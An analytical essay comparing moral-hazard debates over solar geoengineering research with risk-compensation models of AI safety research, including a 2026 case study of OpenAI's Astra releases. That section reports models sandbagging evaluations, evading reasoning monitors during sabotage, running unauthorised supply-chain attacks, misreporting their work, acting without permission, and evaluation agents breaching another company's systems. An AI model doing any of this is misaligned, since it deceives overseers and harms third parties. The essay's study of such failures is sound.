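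Halstead had changed his mind. Halstead (2018), *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, called the decision one of "deep uncertainty". SAI might remove the risk, arguably around 1%, that climate change causes an existential catastrophe, but it would also create new risks of conflict between states that are very hard to estimate. He found it extremely unclear whether the technology would reduce willingness to cut emissions, and he tentatively favoured research that began with governance and security.

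His later argument depends on the date of first use. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, deployment starts at 2 °C, which is about 28 years away if carbon dioxide rises by 3 parts per million a year. That is only a few years after Halstead would begin serious research, so most of the value of the knowledge would be lost. Halstead thinks the risk of unilateral deployment is overstated, while Winsberg thinks it is the main danger, so they disagree about delay largely because they disagree about how states will behave.

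One reader of the post replied that governments seldom build institutions before they need them, citing the United Nations, which was founded after the Second World War. Halstead answered that he did not expect governance to improve by itself. But if that reader is right, waiting would mean developing both the science and the rules in a hurry.

### What happened to ocean iron fertilisation

In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021), Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker argue that research can reduce the temptation to rely on a technology. Their main example is ocean iron fertilisation. Algae grow slowly in parts of the open ocean because the water has too little iron. Adding iron should make them grow faster and absorb carbon dioxide, and when they die, some of the carbon should sink and stay in the deep ocean for centuries. When two scientists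 proposed the method in 1988, it seemed to offer a complete, if risky, answer to global warming.

Critics of ocean iron fertilisation warned that even safe field tests would create moral hazard and lead towards deployment. More than a dozen experiments went ahead, and their results cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised concerns about side effects. Policymakers and funders largely turned to other kinds of carbon removal. In a later study of experts who favour combining several removal methods, fewer than 10% wanted to include iron fertilisation. Bodansky and Parker argue that if scientists had kept to the laboratory, a desperate government might have tried the method on a large scale without knowing its weaknesses.

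The iron fertilisation case shows that field research can discourage use of a method, but not that emissions cuts benefited. Nobody measured whether governments had relied on iron fertilisation or cut emissions faster once it disappointed them. Attention moved to other forms of carbon removal, and any deterrent effect on emissions cuts may have moved with it, as McLaren and Markusson's history of technological promises would suggest. Research also discouraged use only because the method performed badly. Volcanic eruptions have already shown that sulphate particles cool the planet, so experiments are unlikely to discredit SAI in the same way. Bodansky and Parker accept that research might find SAI feasible and safe.

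Bodansky and Parker also cite Britain, where in 2009 the Royal Society, the national academy of science, recommended spending £100 million on geoengineering research. The government funded three solar geoengineering projects and did not renew them when they ended in 2014. By 2021, emissions had fallen by over 30% since the report, and Britain had set a legally binding net-zero target. This counts against the idea that official interest must lead to weaker policy, but as Bodansky and Parker admit, nobody knows how far Britain would have cut emissions without that interest.

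A research fellow at Lancaster University replied in Issues in Science and Technology that Bodansky and Parker overestimated what small experiments could teach. Such tests may show how particles react in the stratosphere, but not how the whole climate would respond. Only a long-term global experiment could show that, and it would amount to deployment. He also criticised computer studies for assuming away technical and political limits, which makes the technology look more controllable than it would be.

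O'Loughlin and Visioni, who support some field experiments, agree that small tests cannot settle most large-scale questions, but argue that they can still improve the models scientists use to study those questions. For example, models differ on how aerosol particles form and grow, which affects how much sunlight the particles reflect and where they travel. This is a reasonable case for particular experiments, but they would improve models gradually rather than produce the kind of clear result that ended enthusiasm for iron fertilisation.

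### Between a ban and freedom

The Lancaster researcher did not want a ban either. He proposed that countries agree on binding international standards, including a duty to consult the public, before carrying out research together. Legal Planet's *Should there be a non use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2023) criticises the US National Academies for putting larger research budgets ahead of public deliberation and international engagement. Agreeing on the rules first would give people who might suffer from deployment a say in the research, but it would also let any government that dislikes the research block it by refusing to agree.

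A moratorium on deployment would be less restrictive than limits on research. In *Hazy Ideas*, Gilman argues for an international moratorium that would not abandon research. Cicerone had proposed in 2006 that scientists agree not to test or deploy geoengineering while research continued. Gardiner asked why a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists should decide the matter for everyone else, and what would stop a government from using the published results. A treaty would address the first concern better than the second. Neither arrangement would do much about mitigation deterrence, because people can still count on future use of the technology during a moratorium.

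Reviewers could also judge each experiment separately. Fitzgerald, Van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Could lessons from medical research ethics inform better conversations and governance*, draw on the history of controversial medical research to suggest an oversight mechanism, defined boundaries and specialised review. O'Loughlin and Visioni propose four tests for field experiments: scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. They also distinguish experiments that improve climate models from feasibility tests, such as measuring how high an aircraft can fly. A cautious funder could pay for the modelling experiments and postpone the feasibility tests, which would bring deployment closer without showing whether it was wise. None of the four tests covers how politicians will use the results, so a reviewer worried about deterrence would have to add one that does.

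Tying research to emissions cuts is the option aimed most directly at mitigation deterrence, and Bodansky and Parker think it deserves further work. A law could allow public spending on solar geoengineering research only while the country stayed within its legal limit on emissions. Ministers could not then neglect the limit and cite the research as a backup. But the law would stop the research when cuts were failing, which is when the country might most need to know whether the technology works.

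A better design might let the research continue but require the government to spend more on emissions cuts whenever the country exceeds its emissions limit. For example, each £1 spent on research in such a year could trigger £10 of additional spending on cuts, so a £20 million research budget would commit the government to an extra £200 million. A later parliament could repeal the rule, and it would not bind companies or other countries. But repeal would require a public vote in parliament, so a government that wanted to use solar geoengineering as an excuse would have to do so openly.

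## Models of how AI developers respond to better safety methods

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems reliable, controllable and less likely to cause serious harm. Their work faces an objection much like the one to solar geoengineering research. A company may respond to better safety methods by building or releasing more powerful systems, and the extra risk may outweigh the risk the methods remove. Modellers usually treat this as risk compensation, the effect Peltzman described in drivers.

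### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer chooses its boldness, x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Boldness might mean how powerful a system the developer releases, or how little it tests the system first. The developer earns 10x − 5x², so each further increase in boldness adds less than the one before. The chance of an accident is hx, where h is the hazard that remains with the best available safety methods, and an accident costs the developer 10.

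In this model, x is the developer's level of boldness and h is the accident risk that each unit of boldness adds. Safety research lowers h. A small increase in boldness raises the developer's benefit by 10 − 10x per unit and the expected loss from accidents by 10h per unit. The developer stops where these are equal, at x = 1 − h, so the risk of an accident is h(1 − h).

| Hazard (h) | Boldness (x) | Accident risk | Developer's expected payoff |
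|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 4.05 |

An advance that cuts the hazard from 0.8 to 0.4 triples the developer's boldness and makes accidents more likely. Cutting the hazard to 0.1 instead makes accidents less likely, because at that level the developer is already almost as bold as it would be if accidents were impossible. Starting from 0.8, an advance lowers the risk of an accident only if it brings the hazard below 0.2.

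The developer gains from both advances, even the one that causes more accidents. If accidents harm nobody else, the developer has just accepted more of them in return for higher earnings. But suppose an accident also causes outsiders a loss of 90, which the developer ignores. Its choices stay the same, and the moderate advance raises the outsiders' expected loss from 14.4 to 21.6, while the developer gains only 1.6.

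The pattern changes if outsiders take over most of the developer's loss. If the developer bears only 2 of the original 10, it chooses x = 1 − 0.2h, and the accident risks at the three hazard levels become 0.67, 0.37 and 0.10. Every safety advance now makes accidents less likely, though at each hazard level they are more likely than when the developer bore the full loss. Fear of accidents was barely holding this developer back, so a safety advance can't lead it to take much more risk. Moral hazard in the strict sense can therefore leave less room for risk compensation.

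### A single lab

In *Notes on risk compensation*, a 2024 forum post, the economist Philip Trammell models one AI lab. People outside the lab do an amount S of safety work, then the lab chooses the capability C of the system it deploys. Humanity survives with probability e^(−C/S). The lab's payoff is C + k if humanity survives and zero otherwise, so k measures how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe.

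The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, or deploying nothing if S is below k. If k is zero, the chance of survival is about 37% however much safety work outsiders do, because the lab uses all the extra safety to deploy more capable systems. If k is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, safety work makes survival less likely. With k = 1, the chance of survival falls from 100% when S is 1 to 61% when S is 2 and 47% when S is 4.

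These results assume that the lab can always gain more by deploying a more capable system. If nothing above C = 3 were worth deploying, the chance of survival would recover to 69% when S is 8 and 90% when S is 30. Trammell compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes had remained as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would have flown and there would have been fewer crashes. Once people were flying widely, further safety work made each flight much safer.

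One reader replied that developers can compensate in this way only if safety concerns are holding them back, and doubted that this was the case. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but expected more restraint if future systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. He also thought that evaluations, which can show a developer that its system is more dangerous than it believed, were less likely to backfire.

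### Rival developers

Competition gives developers another reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is the enmity between teams.

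If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the risk rises to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams'.

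Armstrong and colleagues did not include safety research in their model, but a small extension shows that the type of advance matters. A new method that halved the speed a team loses by taking precautions would have the same effect as doubling µ. It would reduce the risk from 80% to 60% with five uninformed teams and eliminate it with two.

The method could instead make carelessness less dangerous. A winner that took no precautions would then cause a disaster with probability h, rather than with certainty, and precautions would reduce that risk in proportion. The two uninformed teams respond by taking fewer precautions. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 60% as h falls from 1 to 0.8, and peaks at 67% when the teams stop taking precautions altogether. They cannot become any more careless after that, so the risk falls with h, to 40% at h = 0.4 and 10% at h = 0.1.

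Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied safety advances in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, competing companies in the paper's model choose between safer systems and more capable ones. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given capability safer, but companies may use the gain to increase performance, and competition can cancel the whole benefit.

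The exception is a company already working at the limit of what is technically practical, because it cannot respond to a breakthrough by going further. Small safety advances therefore help most when companies care little about safety. If companies are already fairly cautious, only the largest advances are certain to help. Modeling Cooperation considers it "highly unlikely" that an advance would increase total risk, because in this model that happens only if the advance works at every level of performance and the contest follows a particular formula.

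*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gain technical knowledge over time. In each period they can wait, deploy a safer version of a technology, or deploy a more capable one that is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. Improving safety can raise the total risk until safety reaches a certain point, after which further improvements always lower it. The states reach that point sooner if they are more hostile to each other, because hostile states need less encouragement to deploy dangerous versions.

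A state that is slightly behind may also cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players similarly chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

### The safety tax

Making an AI system safe may take extra money, time or computing power, or reduce the system's performance. Researchers call this burden the "safety tax" or "alignment tax". According to the forum entry *Alignment tax*, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax and doing research that reduces it.

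Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competing developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Safety can become more expensive as performance rises. If spending on safety stays the same, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about θ%, where θ is a parameter of the model. If θ is 0.5, doubling performance cuts safety by about 29%. A developer that spent the savings from a cheaper safety method on performance would therefore lose some safety by spending less on it, and some because higher performance makes safety more expensive. Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidies for the more safety-conscious developers do not reliably promote safety when their competitors are almost as safety-conscious.

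*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on how many firms are competing. A safety method that freed resources might have similarly mixed effects, though the abstract does not cover that case.

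The safety tax need not be the same for every system or task. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes that it should vary with a technology's capability. This matters for risk compensation because a method that made only weaker systems safer would give a developer a reason to keep using them. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a 2026 forum post, suggests reserving expensive safeguards for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. For example, if all tasks initially cost the same and safeguards made 1% of them ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by 9%. Competitors would then find it harder to undercut a careful developer than if the safeguards covered every task.

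Some safety methods may not reduce a model's performance at all. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that reason in written steps, which improves their performance and makes them easier to oversee. Developers have good reason to adopt such a method, but it also makes their systems more capable.

### Can safety research persuade developers to wait?

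In the models so far, developers respond to safety methods that already exist. If methods are still improving, a developer also has a reason to wait for better ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. The level of capability that safety methods can handle rises at a constant speed g, where a firm's top speed is 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below this safe level. If either firm goes above it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

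Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard above the safe level is a constant λ, the firms can sustain a safe pace when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is at most (1 − g)α, racing forever is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm would gain by changing course alone.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.8 lies between them, so the firms might either race or keep to the safe pace. If faster safety research raises g to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. If research instead halves the hazard to 0.4 and leaves g at 0.5, the safe pace is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that had been developing AI without any danger would start to race because the danger of racing had become small enough to accept.

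Faster safety progress therefore encourages restraint in this model, while a lower hazard encourages racing. Real safety research may have both effects, and the model does not estimate which would be larger. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced systems for a time before release.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares more safety effort with a common limit on speed. In the model, three labs each choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and lowers the hazard at every later stage, which makes delay valuable. But each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds and wants to arrive before its rivals.

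In the main scenario, the labs race through the critical period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% lowers that chance to 53.6%. A common rule on research effort, designed to maximise the labs' joint payoff, lowers it to 4.1% by lengthening the period to 69 months.

Safety effort still helps in this model, but far less than slowing down. The gap depends heavily on the assumptions. In Gan's formula, five times as much computing power for safety speeds up learning by only about 62%. The 75% figure comes from an illustrative scenario, not from data. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

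### Comparison with solar geoengineering

An AI developer can respond to a safety advance more directly than a government can respond to solar geoengineering. The company that decides whether to release a system may employ the people who made it safer. The company can take more risk without a change in public opinion, law or carbon prices, so fewer things have to go wrong for the research to lead to harm.

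A severe AI disaster could destroy the developer along with everyone else, whereas much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on later generations. Self-interest should therefore restrain AI developers more than emitters, so there is more restraint for a safety advance to erode. For smaller accidents that mainly hurt users or the public, the developer is more like a country whose emissions harm others.

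The biggest difference is that a successful AI safety method makes the system itself less likely to cause harm, while solar geoengineering only masks warming. A large enough advance in AI safety can therefore lower total risk even if developers respond by taking as much risk as they can. Any extra emissions that geoengineering encouraged would make a termination shock worse, however well the cooling worked.

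Some AI safety methods might also mask a danger. For example, training might stop a model from misbehaving in tests without removing the cause, and the fault might appear only after the developer had built a more powerful model. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could do harm in this way even if nobody becomes more reckless. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk lets her climb higher, so it makes her fall worse. If AI is certain to fail eventually, and later failures are worse because the systems are more powerful, postponing the first failure does harm.

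The argument works only if failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that safety could improve faster than danger grows, but they doubt it because safety measures rely on fallible people and near-perfect safety is extremely hard to achieve. These are reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that every safety method only postpones failure, as the chalk does. A method that removes a fault can prevent the failure that fault would have caused.

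## The claim that AI safety research makes risky development acceptable

In the models just described, a developer takes more risk because its systems have become safer. Some critics of AI safety research make a broader claim: that it makes risky development acceptable to people who would otherwise resist it, even if it makes nothing safer. The claim comes in four versions:

- Safety work reassures regulators and the public, who then put less pressure on developers.
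- It turns unruly systems into products that people will pay for, and the revenue pays for more powerful systems.
- It gives companies a reputation for caution that they have not earned.
- It draws cautious people into companies that build dangerous systems, where they end up helping to build them.

Only the argument that AI safety research reassures people closely resembles the usual objection to solar geoengineering research. Safety research can also speed up development by improving products, even if nobody feels safer.

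### Human feedback and the success of ChatGPT

The most detailed argument about products concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making language models behave as people want. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, saw it as a basic step that researchers had to take before working on harder problems, such as how to supervise a system whose actions people cannot easily judge.

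In early 2023 Christiano published a defence of this work, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed it in the comments. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that had attracted far less attention. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Habryka thought it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft, two companies he considered less careful than the laboratories then in the lead.

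Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that OpenAI could have achieved much the same effect by training the model on examples of good conversations.

A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer a test of RLHF's value. It behaved so erratically that Habryka called it "economically unviable", and he believed, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But a third participant pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, which suggested that Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney's failure alone therefore could not establish how valuable RLHF was.

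Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggested. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it, and Christiano was probably willing to accept that. Neither had data on how much releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward, but Christiano guessed one to four weeks and Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. If the share was exactly half, RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at most two weeks on Christiano's figures and by one to two months on Habryka's.

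Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. Habryka objected that researchers had defended the same work by saying that few others would do it. If RLHF was coming anyway, the early work can only have changed when it arrived, which reduces both the benefit and the harm. Christiano accepted this, and said the benefit was an earlier start on the next problems, while the method had little commercial value. He said much of that head start was wasted, because the follow-up research worked poorly on the models of the time and he had underestimated how large a model it needed by a factor of about 100.

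He was more persuasive on whether researchers should hold back useful methods to slow AI down. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He also expected that holding RLHF back would make people underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Fabre and Wagner's argument against solar geoengineering research has a similar weakness because it also relies on ignorance.

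### Systems that only look safe

Christiano also answered critics who say that RLHF "covers up problems" and gives people a false sense of security. People reward answers that look good to them, but those answers can be wrong. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list of objections on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a critic named Steiner, who wrote that the method does whatever makes the human "hit the 'approve' button", even if that means deceiving them. A developer that relied on such ratings might release a system that had learned to hide its faults.

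Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak supervision, to study the faults RLHF might hide. He also doubted that leaving superficial faults in place would force anyone to look for deeper solutions, since developers would find some other quick fix. This is a good answer for researchers, who know the method's limits, but it does less to address the worry about customers and legislators, who see only the polished product.

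A company can also mislead people about how much of its progress is in safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher "safety" scores as the result of safety work, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

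Ren and colleagues' finding shows that such a claim would be easy to make, but not that companies have made it or that anyone believed it. A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can also measure real improvements in safety, since a model that understands instructions better may make fewer dangerous mistakes. They propose defining AI safety research as work on goals that researchers can separate, in the data, from general progress in capability. This would stop companies from presenting gains from scale as progress in safety, but it could exclude methods that improve both safety and capability, perhaps including Google DeepMind's example of models that reason in written steps.

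### Cautious people inside the companies

Christiano thought his critics had a better example than RLHF. He wrote that the "big argument for negative impact" was that people motivated by safety had been involved in training language models at all. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had made him one of the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

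Habryka described how concern for safety can attract talent. Christiano had suggested that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed something equally good without the earlier research. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka added that Anthropic was the only other laboratory with its own RLHF programme, and that many of its staff had come from the same group. If he is right, people who joined one company out of concern for safety later made up much of a competitor's staff.

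One reply is that these companies would be more dangerous without such people. This depends on whether cautious employees can stop anything, and until recently there was little public evidence that they could. It also depends on who would otherwise fill their jobs. If a safety researcher declines a job, it may go to someone equally skilled but less worried, and development would then continue at the same speed with less caution. If skilled people are scarce, though, the refusal slows the company down.

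### What the release of GPT-6 Astra rested on

OpenAI's releases in 2026 give a better test of these arguments, because the company had set out its requirements in writing beforehand. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks. For a model at the "Critical" level, it requires adequate safeguards even during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

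On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model called Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the company's tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

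The company relied on several layers of protection:

- It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and to refuse more of them from accounts that seemed risky.
- Separate software looked for signs of misuse across conversations.
- Only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first.
- Monitors read the model's reasoning and actions, and could stop a task if the model seemed to be exceeding its instructions.

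Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to get around its cyber rules, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 4.8. But a better refusal rate does not by itself make a release safer than the one before, because risk compensation could cancel the improvement. If wider or more determined use led to five times as many attempts, slightly more would succeed than before, and each success would give an attacker a more capable tool. Other layers of protection would catch some of these, so this calculation is a poor guide to the final risk.

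OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately perform badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it broke security rules less often than Sol in other tests. A critic can fairly say that a weakening safeguard still counted towards the case for release. But outsiders know about the weakness only because OpenAI's researchers looked for it and the company reported it.

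The comparison with Sol was incomplete. OpenAI had set traps to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But on 28 September, 25 days after the release, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be right because they come from different situations, but OpenAI's tests did not prove that Astra behaves well in general.

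### The model that OpenAI cancelled

On the day AISI published that result, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October, and its annual developer conference was a day away (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was more capable than earlier ones but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

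This is the clearest evidence for the reply that safety research slows releases and that cautious employees can stop one. It also counters part of the safetywashing charge. This more capable model scored worse on OpenAI's tests of honesty and obedience, which would not have happened if the tests had measured only general capability.

The delay was short, however. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. Zeff reported that OpenAI would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable still. Over the summer, the company had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August under stricter rules. The evaluation was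 meant to measure danger but did harm, although it also led OpenAI to tighten its security.

The cancellation can also support critics. It suggests that OpenAI's rules sometimes constrain what it does. If so, the company might have withheld GPT-6 Astra had its safeguards been worse, and it would have needed safety work to release a model rated Critical. A defender who says that safety standards stop dangerous releases has to accept that meeting those standards allows releases.

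Whether this increased the total risk depends on what OpenAI would have done if nobody had known how to build adequate safeguards. It might have kept the model private for years, or it might have relaxed one of its own rules. Commercial pressure makes relaxing the rule more likely. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both joined calls in September for slower development and stronger safety measures. OpenAI nonetheless released a new flagship two months later. If even the heads of the leading companies cannot slow the race by asking, a lack of safety research seems unlikely to stop it.

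Different kinds of safety research also have different effects. Tests that find faults stopped GPT-6.1 and delayed GPT-6, while methods that fix or contain faults allowed GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 to go ahead. This fits Trammell's suggestion that evaluations are less likely to backfire than other safety work. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because a company that finds a fault will usually try to fix it and release the model.

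### GPT-6.2 Astra and the British test

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber risk as well. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, has separate chapters on threat modelling and safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, summarised the company's approach as training models to behave well, containing them in isolated environments during research, blocking harmful use, and monitoring.

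Outside testers found a gap in one of these layers before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help users evade the screening meant to prevent biological misuse. With the separate blocking software switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had always refused, so users would probably have been protected even without the update, but by only one of the two layers OpenAI intended.

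On 1 December AISI reported how dangerous the model would be without its cyber safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design and build, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

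| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If the 12 runs were independent, a perfect record makes it likely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so attacks on a real company might fail more often. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

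The institute stressed that the results do not reflect what the public can do with the model, because it had switched off the cyber safeguards. The results therefore do not show that the release was reckless, but they do show how much depends on the safeguards, which try to stop people from using the dangerous ability without removing it from the model. Relying on such safeguards is the closest parallel in AI to reflecting sunlight while carbon dioxide accumulates. The ability grows with each new model, and all of it would be available at once if someone stole the model or found a reliable way around its refusals. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of its models partly for this reason. A method that removed a model's tendency to help attackers, whatever its instructions, would be a more fundamental fix, but nobody has shown that such a method works reliably.

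Better tools for looking inside models might one day show whether a safeguard has removed a fault or only hidden it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that the company already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have little reason to publish that limitation, though few members of the public will read it.

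### Does safety research reassure anyone?

The claim that safety research reassures people is the easiest to test but seems to have been tested the least. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment that measures whether learning about AI safety research makes people more willing to accept risky development, or any study that compares this effect with the one in solar geoengineering. OpenAI's framework lists building trust among its aims, but this does not show that the framework succeeds in building it.

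The British response in December suggests the opposite, at least for officials. Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of the AISI network, reacted to the safety test results by telling organisations to reassess their defences now. The specialists' alarm resembles the "clarion call" effect in the climate surveys. But officials whose job is to look for threats may react differently from voters or from ministers who want investment in AI.

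The survey experiments on solar geoengineering would be easy to adapt. Researchers could tell everyone that a company plans to release a model able to break into well-protected networks, then divide them at random into groups:

- One group would read nothing more.
- One would read that the company has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and monitors its use.
- One would read the same account together with its limits, such as the finding that the model can sometimes evade its monitors.
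- One would read an equally long text about the model's commercial benefits, to separate the effect of safety claims from that of good news in general.

All participants would then say whether the government should allow the release and whether they support a law requiring outside approval. The experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point change from 50%. That would make it about seven times as large as Antoan and colleagues' climate experiment.

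If people accepted the release more readily after learning about safeguards that really reduce the danger, they would be responding sensibly, as patients do when they accept an operation because surgery has become safer. A rise in acceptance would be worrying if it were about as large whether or not people read about the safeguards' limits, or if it followed false claims. Raimi and her colleagues' results for the text that oversold geoengineering suggest that exaggerated claims about AI safety deserve the most attention.

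Opinion is also only loosely connected to what companies do, as Corry argued about climate policy. A better study could examine whether a legislature weakened or dropped an AI bill after companies announced new safeguards, and whether officials cited those safeguards as their reason. Companies often announce safeguards when they face criticism, so the researcher would need to compare the bill with similar ones in places where the announcement attracted less notice.
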